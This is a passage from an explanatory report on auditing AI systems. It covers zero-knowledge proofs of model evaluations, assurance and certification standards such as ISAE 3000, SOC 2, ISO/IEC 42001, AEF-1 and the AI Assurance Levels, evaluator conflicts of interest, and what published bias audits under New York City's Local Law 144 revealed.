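1. The auditor chooses the measure, here the difference between the model's average errors on the two dialects, and the range of values that counts as a pass. The developer discloses the model's architecture, meaning its structure without the weights.
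2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. Only now does the auditor choose the test passages and send them over. The developer can't adjust the model to suit them without breaking the commitment.
4. The developer runs the model and reports the difference. It also commits to the values that each layer of the network produced along the way.
5. The developer proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights, working back from the reported result to the test passages.
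6. The auditor checks that the layers link up and that the result falls in the agreed range.

The auditor can check a reported computation much faster than the developer can prove it, because random checks can replace a full recalculation. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers. If a developer claims that weights W times inputs X equals Y, the auditor can pick a random row of numbers r and compare r × Y with (r × W) × X, which takes far less work than computing W × X. The calculation uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, so if any entry in Y is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge proofs use related checks on committed values, so the auditor never sees W.

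Anyone who has the commitment, the test passages and the proof can repeat step 6, so readers of an audit report would not have to take the auditor's word for the result. They would still need evidence, such as a public timestamp, that the developer published the commitment before seeing the tests. Unless an enclave keeps the passages secret, the developer sees them in step 3, and the auditor can't reuse them as secret questions.

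### What the proofs cost

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZKAudit, the earliest system to do this for modern neural networks. ZKAudit was built for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, and it also proved that the committed weights came from training on a committed dataset. The paper puts the cost of checking an image classifier for demographic disparities, or for copyrighted training images, at $108. Checking whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular film cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. The most thorough audit, which involved training the recommender twice to see how its behaviour changed, cost $8,456.

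Proving every step of training would be far too slow for a large language model, so Liang and colleagues prove only how the finished model performs, and Lim and Yong prove randomly chosen parts of a single run.

| Source | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | One training step on one image | 328 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
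| Liang and colleagues | Llama, 1.1 billion | One run on 512 tokens | 53 seconds (estimate) | 0.4 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Largest model in the study, 13 billion | One run on 512 tokens | 131 seconds (estimate) | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | All 47 parts of one very short run | 1,256 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Lim and Yong | Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of the 163 parts of one very short run | 1,259 seconds | 46 seconds |

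Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on artificial numbers, and added up the results, rather than timing a complete proof for a real model. Computing the commitment takes another two to three and a half minutes for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the developer does this only once. At about 50 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 test passages would take a single graphics processor about 14 hours, which is slow but feasible for a yearly audit. Lim and Yong timed actual proofs, which ran on ordinary processors with a limit of eight tokens.

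The largest model in the table had the weakest guarantee. Lim and Yong always prove the parts of the run that involve the question and the answer, and in this case they also proved three chosen at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 were false, the chance of selecting it would be 3/161, or about 2%. An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it. The system is also not zero-knowledge, since its proofs may leak information about the weights.

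*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose readers want to trust only the cryptography. It considers sampling better for systems that produce results constantly, and secure hardware better where everyone trusts the chip maker.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about committed weights doesn't show that customers are using those weights. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment identifies particular weights, not the product name a company sells them under. An auditor could compare the committed model's answers with the public system's, or the developer could serve the model from an enclave. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already does something similar with a cloud service whose public policy states the approved versions of the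 model, its software and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives). The prompt matters because the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions, and a commitment to the weights doesn't cover instructions or filters added around the model.

Even an honest developer may prove something about a model that differs slightly from the original. These proofs work on whole numbers, so both teams converted the weights to a simplified form. Lim and Yong compared the converted TinyLlama with the original at 334,705 points in a test text, and the two predicted the same next token about 85% of the time. A safety result for one version might well not hold for the other, so an auditor would have to test separately whether it does.

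A proof also can't show that the test was a good one. If the auditor's passages omit the dialect that the model handles worst, the proof will certify a reassuring result that leaves out the model's worst performance. Liang and colleagues say that their certificate is evidence about one property, not a general guarantee of safety.

A proof also doesn't show that the data are accurate. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against someone tampering with the training data before the developer commits to it. Fairness audits have the same problem with group labels. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system that proves a developer trained a simple type of model under a fairness constraint, without revealing the data. If the developer had recorded some applicants' race or sex wrongly, the proof would still be valid, but the model could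 be unfair. To find such errors, someone would have to compare the records with the people they describe.

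## What do audit standards require?

Audit standards govern how auditors judge whether the results support the company's claims about its product, and how they may word that judgement. Most of the standards an AI auditor could follow come from accounting or the certification of management systems, but evaluators have recently written two frameworks specifically for AI.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

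Accountants often check things other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions figures. The main international standard for this work is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. In an assurance engagement, the standard's term for this work, an auditor measures something against criteria and reports a conclusion meant to give other people more confidence in the result.

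Suppose a vendor states that its hiring tool had a fairness gap between men and women of less than 5 percentage points last year, and hires an accounting firm to check. The engagement has these parts:

- Subject matter: how the tool treated applicants that year.
- Criteria: the method for measuring the gap, and the 5-point limit.
- Evidence: the tool's logs, the vendor's calculations, the auditor's own recalculations, answers from staff.
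- Conclusion: a written statement, addressed to the employers who use the tool or whoever else will rely on it, about whether the vendor's claim is right.

Audit criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. A vendor may write its own criteria, but if it left out part-time jobs because the gap was worst there, the criteria would be neither complete nor neutral, and the auditor should refuse to use them. The privacy assessments that measured companies like Google against their own goals show why these requirements matter.

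### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, and readers can tell them apart by the grammar of the conclusion. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the vendor's statement is correct in all material respects." With limited assurance, the auditor says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the statement was materially wrong. ("Material" means large enough to affect the decisions of the people relying on it.)

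Reasonable assurance also takes more work than limited assurance. For limited assurance on the hiring tool, the auditor might interview the staff who calculated the gap, check whether the monthly figures look plausible, and investigate anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also recalculate the gap from the logs, trace a sample of applicants back to their application forms, and test whether anyone could have altered the records.

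Reasonable assurance means that the auditor has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, but not to zero. Limited assurance can be anything from barely more than trivial to just short of reasonable, so an auditor who gives it must summarise the work done. Neither level corresponds to a percentage. In a limited assurance report, the summary matters more than the conclusion, because "nothing came to our attention" is decent evidence after a month of looking but very weak evidence after an afternoon.

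### Types of opinion

An auditor who is satisfied gives an unmodified conclusion, often called a clean or unqualified opinion. Otherwise, the type of opinion depends on what went wrong and how far the problem extends.

| Problem | Serious but confined | Serious and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

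If the hiring vendor's figures were right for every job except warehouse work, the auditor could give a qualified opinion, which says that the claim is correct "except for" that category. If the figures were wrong throughout, the auditor would give an adverse opinion. If the vendor had deleted most of its logs, the auditor would have to disclaim, which means declining to reach a conclusion.

A disclaimer gives readers no assurance, though it is easy to misread as mild criticism or a sort of pass. ISAE 3000 also bars auditors from accepting an engagement if they can see that the client's restrictions would force them to disclaim, unless a law requires it. This rule would exclude many possible AI audits.

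### Procedures without an opinion

A client who doesn't need an opinion can ask for agreed-upon procedures under the international standard ISRS 4400. The client and the auditor agree on a list of checks, and the auditor does them and reports the findings. For example, the auditor might write, "We took 50 applicants from the vendor's log and compared the recorded sex with the application form. They matched in 47 cases and differed in 3." The auditor would not judge whether three mismatches are too many or whether the tool is fair.

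These reports are cheap, precise and useful to a reader who knows the subject, but they can mislead because someone else chose the checks. A vendor could agree to 20 checks that it knows it will pass, and the report would be accurate and look thorough. The standard itself does not require the auditor to be independent, but the report must say whether the auditor was required to be.

### One audit, two reports

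SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports are a well-established way to publish the result of an audit whose details are confidential. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed them for companies that handle other people's data, such as cloud providers. The auditor checks the company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

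The SOC 2 report is for customers and others who know enough to interpret it, and they usually receive it under a confidentiality agreement. It describes the system in detail, and a Type 2 report also lists every test of the controls with its result. The company can have the same auditor issue a SOC 3 report from the same work and publish it on its website. The SOC 3 report contains the auditor's opinion, management's statement and a short description of the system, but not the tests.

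Suppose a company requires two people to approve every software change, and the auditor samples 25 changes and finds one with a single approval. The auditor may decide that this isn't serious enough to alter the opinion. A SOC 2 reader would still see the exception and could ask about it, whereas a SOC 3 reader would see only a clean opinion. A qualified opinion should appear in both reports, so the public SOC 3 report omits detail without changing the auditor's conclusion. The public account of HireVue's audit lacked this safeguard because the company wrote it itself.

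An AI company's SOC 2 report is useful evidence about who can get into its systems and customer data. The SOC 2 criteria don't cover whether the company's chatbot gives dangerous advice.

### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems, assess their effects on people and society, assign responsibility, keep records, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and what to tell users. The organisation chooses which of them apply and records its reasons in a statement of applicability.

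A certification body then inspects the management system in two stages. Its auditors first read the documents to see whether the system is fully described and ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check at least once a year. The certificate names the organisation, the standard, the dates and the scope, which may be the whole company or one department.

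ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, such as what their auditors need to know about AI. Without it, a certification body could have sent auditors who had experience with quality manuals but none with model evaluations.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not show that a given model is safe or fair, mainly because the organisation sets its own limits. Suppose one hiring vendor allows a fairness gap of up to 2 points and another allows 15. If each measures its gap, documents the result and acts when the gap exceeds its limit, both could be certified. An auditor might question the 15-point limit, but the standard contains no number to compare it with. Auditors also see only a sample of records, and a careful process can still produce a bad model, for example if the vendor tests on too few people to notice a gap. The general rules for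 certification bodies address this problem by forbidding companies from displaying the certification mark on a product or in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that auditors should examine the process as well as the product, as inspectors of drug makers and nuclear plants do, because some faults can't be seen in the finished product. For example, someone may have tampered with the training data in a way that no test of the final model reveals. Auditors need both kinds of evidence, but Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, find that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both how people build a system and what it does.

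### AEF-1

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard for the relationship between an evaluator and a developer. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum released the standard in December 2025, and Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum.

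Besides the disclosures about access and publication, AEF-1 sets conditions on independence. The developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it, and disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation. A checklist covers specific conflicts, such as someone working on the evaluation while employed by the developer or a direct competitor. METR filled in the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report.

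Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is an example of what the policy condition produces. It discloses that in 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this came as unrestricted donations, and the policy reports no funding from the companies themselves. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. A reader may well find the combined 38% uncomfortably high for an organisation that evaluates those companies' models, and can raise that objection only because Transluce published the figures.

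The most detailed criticism of AEF-1, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), compares it with the conflict-of-interest rules of medical and scientific journals. AEF-1's clearest weak point is its question about simultaneous employment. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it, or hopes to be hired by it can answer "no". The journal *PNAS* asks about interests from the previous 48 months.

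During an assessment of Anthropic before its planned stock market listing, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "no". Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures page for this, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't cover them. But in the same post, Bak-Coleman reports that a contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it covered, and that this is missing from that report's checklist.

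The rule against control also has a gap. It covers only the developer whose system is under evaluation, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Goodfire had taken investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their guidelines. Someone with ties to a competing drug maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

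AEF-1 partly addresses this, because its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broader than the checklist questions, and a conscientious evaluator would report a job offer under it. But checklists exist largely for people who are busy or less conscientious, and they tend to answer only what is asked. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also criticises the Forum's members for sharing funders and staff with the industry. Such ties make gaps in the checklist more worrying than they would be in a field where evaluators and developers rarely mix.

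The AI Evaluator Forum doesn't treat AEF-1 as sufficient. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms but says far more work is needed. The letter also asks for tougher conditions for evaluators who work inside companies, including having no other significant business with the developers.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's findings, which AEF-1 doesn't do. The levels address an error they think is common in AI audits, where the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor might test a developer's main chatbot thoroughly and never learn of a version with weaker safeguards made for one customer. Or the public service might be secure while the servers that store the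 weights are not, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. At each higher level the auditor sees more, so fewer such errors are possible.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Should catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
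| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety cases, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools or hardware; collusion |
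| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's statements. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of them without verifying them. At AAL-2, the auditor uses them as a guide but bases the conclusion mainly on direct evidence, for instance by re-running a sample of the company's tests and checking that the audited model is the one customers get. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could report that they had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own rules for approving the release.

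METR's reviews of Anthropic have features of both. METR read unredacted risk reports, which is typical of AAL-2, but it also relied heavily on Anthropic's written answers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they warn are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above that. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and, if serious investment began soon, the upper two levels perhaps in early and late 2027.

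The names of the AALs can mislead anyone who knows accounting. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", but an AAL-1 audit doesn't have to follow ISAE 3000, and no AAL is called "reasonable assurance". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

More seriously, confidence may not rise with access as smoothly as the table suggests. The entries for what each level should catch are expert estimates, not measured detection rates. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, tools that inspected a model's internals did no better overall than well-designed questions from outside. The levels seem more reliable as a description of which kinds of dishonesty an auditor could notice at all. For example, even a skilled auditor has little chance of discovering a secret training run without seeing records of computing use.

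### Where an audit from published documents falls

An audit that uses only published documents falls below AAL-1, which requires access to the system and some private information. An auditor who called it "limited assurance" as the AALs define the term would be overstating the result.

Under ISAE 3000, whether an auditor can give an opinion from published reports alone depends on the claim. An auditor could give reasonable assurance on the statement "Every safety test in this system card is reported with the number of prompts and the number of failures" after reading the card carefully, because the statement is about the document itself. Reading published reports would not produce enough evidence for an opinion on the claim "This model is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon," so the auditor would have to decline the job or disclaim an opinion. Many useful claims fall between these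 two, such as a claim that a company kept its promise to publish its test results before release.

Under ISAE 3000, the auditor should also ask the company to confirm in writing that it has provided all relevant information, much as METR did with its assurance checklist. A reviewer who works from a company's website without its cooperation has no such confirmation.

Agreed-upon procedures are often a better fit. A reviewer could compare every figure in a system card with the same figure in the risk report and list the differences, or recalculate each error margin from the published counts. Readers would know exactly what the reviewer checked and would not mistake the list for a verdict on the model. A reviewer who needs nothing from the developer can also stay independent more easily than one with deeper access, because they have less reason to please it.

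### Can standards do harm?

Manheim and colleagues think that current efforts to write standards for AI can be "actively harmful", mainly because fixed standards become outdated while people keep relying on them. A safety standard that suited ChatGPT when it launched in 2022 would have been badly insufficient by the end of 2023, because OpenAI had replaced the underlying model and added images. In early 2023, other programmers also released AutoGPT, which made text-only models carry out multi-step plans, and no internal audit of those models had tested for that. Despite these changes, a company could still have truthfully said that it met the old standard.

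Fixed tests also leak. Manheim and colleagues cite the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers. They also worry that competing standards divide the field's efforts, and that standards written by industry lack credibility and undermine better ones.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, gives sensible reasons for third-party assessments in its industry guidance. They can help to confirm a developer's safety claims, add methods that are independent of the developer's, and supplement its expertise. But the Forum recommends assessments "where appropriate", so a developer could follow this guidance and still decide that an outside assessment was not appropriate for its riskiest model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly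 built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

An assurance engagement is impossible without criteria, so auditors have to start with some. If every auditor invents their own, a developer can pick an auditor whose criteria it already meets, and readers can't compare results that rest on different definitions. Government AI institutes have also argued for common methods. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an international network of such institutes has finished its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators, partly to make evaluations more comparable.

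Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to follow standards, but they want a standing body to keep those standards current. The remaining question is which standards to adopt before such a body exists, and the answer probably depends on the kind of rule. A fixed list of tests, or a score that counts as safe, can become misleading within a year. Rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest go out of date much more slowly, because a job offer from the developer will be as relevant to an audit in 2030 as it is now. Early versions of those rules will have gaps, but critics can point to the exact clause, as Bak-Coleman did with AEF-1, and the fix may be as simple as replacing "simultaneously" with "in the past four years".

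## What happened where the law required published audits?

Most of these standards are voluntary, but New York City and the European Union have passed laws that require some audits and make companies publish the results. New York's Local Law 144 covers software for hiring and promotion, and the EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers have examined the New York reports in detail, and most of their findings are discouraging.

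### Who must publish what in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, they must post on their website a summary of the latest audit and the date they begin using the tool. They must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications it assesses.

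The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced the law since July 2023.

An auditor counts as independent under these rules if it had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool. It also can't have a job with, or a significant financial stake in, the employer or the vendor during the audit. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also leave out some of the historical data, such as particular months, as long as the report discloses this.

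The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a decision and gives the interview and references 30% each. If it weighted all three equally and never let the score overrule other conclusions, it could use the same tool without an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets the definition.

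### Calculating an impact ratio

The audits measure bias with the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the formula is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor has to calculate ratios of selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.98.

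US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring process disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and doesn't determine whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

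Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but it means that years of audits can pass without a published figure for the smallest groups.

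Many tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 20 are all men. The impact ratio is 1.0, even though an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

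### How pooled data can hide a gap

A small employer may have too few applicants for a useful audit, so the rules allow several employers that use the same tool to rely on one audit of their combined data. Each must contribute its own historical data if it has any.

Suppose employer A uses a tool to select 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while employer B selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. This could easily happen if the employers are filling different jobs or have chosen different cut-off scores.

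| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 (for women) |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 (for men) |
| Combined | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both employers fall well below the four-fifths threshold, yet both could post an audit with a perfect score. A woman who read that audit on employer A's website before applying would get the wrong impression.

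Pooling employers' data can also create a gap between men and women that exists at none of them. Suppose one employer has 90 male and 10 female applicants and selects 60% of each sex, while another has 10 men and 90 women and selects 20% of each. The combined selection rates are 56% for men and 24% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

Separate figures for each employer would let a reader spot both problems, but the reports rarely give them. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, and often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. An employer that had only just bought a tool might have contributed no data. They also found what they call "silent duplicates", results that appear in more than one place without explanation. For example, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer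 and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses.

### Looking for the reports

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

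The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both a report and a notice. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample is also skewed towards professional jobs, and compliance may be different for other kinds of jobs.

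The study found no report for 95% of employers, but it can't show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer in this group might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted its report where nobody would look, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that are required to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

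Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. Posting a ratio below 0.8 gives a potential plaintiff evidence for a discrimination case, which can cost much more than the highest possible fine for using one tool for a year (365 × $1,500, or $547,500). A lawyer could rationally advise a client to risk the fine.

Some employers seem to have made this calculation. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that posted a report with low ratios for two groups and took it down before their study began. They couldn't find out why, and the employer may just have stopped using the tool.

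### What the published reports contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for about 18 months, much longer than the students did. They found 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report the researchers cite, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

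At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. In the earlier study, only 9 of 386 ratios were that low. These results are closer than they look, because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. An audit that covers every category in the city's example has 23 ratios. If each has a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits will have at least one that low. This assumes that the ratios are independent, which isn't quite true. Most published ratios therefore pass the four-fifths rule, but a typical report has a fair chance of containing one that doesn't. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex.

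The published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have more reason to withhold them. Auditors said in the same interviews that many tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule.

In 16% of the reports, the audit relied on test data instead of data from real applicants. The rules allow this when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant result. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a standard random-number function, so the audit couldn't show whether the tool itself was fair. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

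Basic facts were often missing too. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the type of job in 62% of the audits, or the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86%. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the formula divides by the highest rate. Auditors had generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The impact ratio was one of the simplest calculations in the law, and the city had published worked examples.

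The public statements about these audits were more confident than the evidence warranted. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Another report included a dashboard, based only on test data, with every result coloured green.

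### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked data on the race or sex of at least some applicants. In several, the applicants left out of the calculations for this reason far outnumbered those included. The rules require the report to state how many applicants were left out but don't limit the number.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must be somewhere between

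s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower figure is correct if all x belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper figure is correct if the tool selected them all.

In the city's worked example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 52% of White applicants, so the published ratio is 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If race was unknown for all of them and they were all Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 66%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. The published ratio is therefore compatible both with serious discrimination against Black applicants and with a tool that favours them.

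By this method, 70% of the published ratios with enough information for the calculation could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are very unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, the figure would fall to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a report that gives ratios to two or three decimal places.

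### What the auditors thought

Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, describes interviews that two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, held with auditors and other experts in 2023. She concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a strong system of independent audits that made hiring fairer. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed and had no clear standards for their role. One interviewee, from a company familiar with how the law was drafted, blamed lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing its scope.

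Groves also found some benefits. The law gave auditors a standard test, which they had lacked before. Auditors also reported that the law had led some companies to adopt wider practices for responsible AI. This is weak evidence because auditors have an interest in believing that audits help, but they were better placed to notice such changes than anyone reading the reports. One interviewee saw the law as a bad first attempt that would make later ones better.

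### Enforcement

For its first two years, the law depended mostly on complaints from the public, and DCWP received almost none. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work when the law passed. Mayuga called the agency's method "an education-first approach".

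The New York State Comptroller then reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DCWP had received only two complaints in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). One reason may be that complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

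The complaint system also had a deeper problem, because applicants usually can't tell whether an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight it gave the tool's score. If the employer posts nothing, they have little basis for a complaint.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP hadn't used its own formal workbook for investigations or consulted the city's technology office.

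Researchers had already identified these 32 companies as having published audits. If the agency found so little in reports that anyone could read, it was very unlikely to find the employers that had published nothing.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the city's response. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected. DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, closer checks of published audits, and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the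 Comptroller had found. The first two seem like the most important changes it could have made.

The prospects for enforcement improved in 2026. The agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and the mayor gave the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal.

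Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An employer can't satisfy the law just by disclosing a bad result.

### Was the lack of inside access to blame?

Only a small part of the failure in New York came from auditing without source code. To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs to know who applied, which group they belonged to and what the tool decided, none of which is in the code or the weights.

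| Problem | Main cause | Would access to the model's internals have helped? |
|---|---|---|
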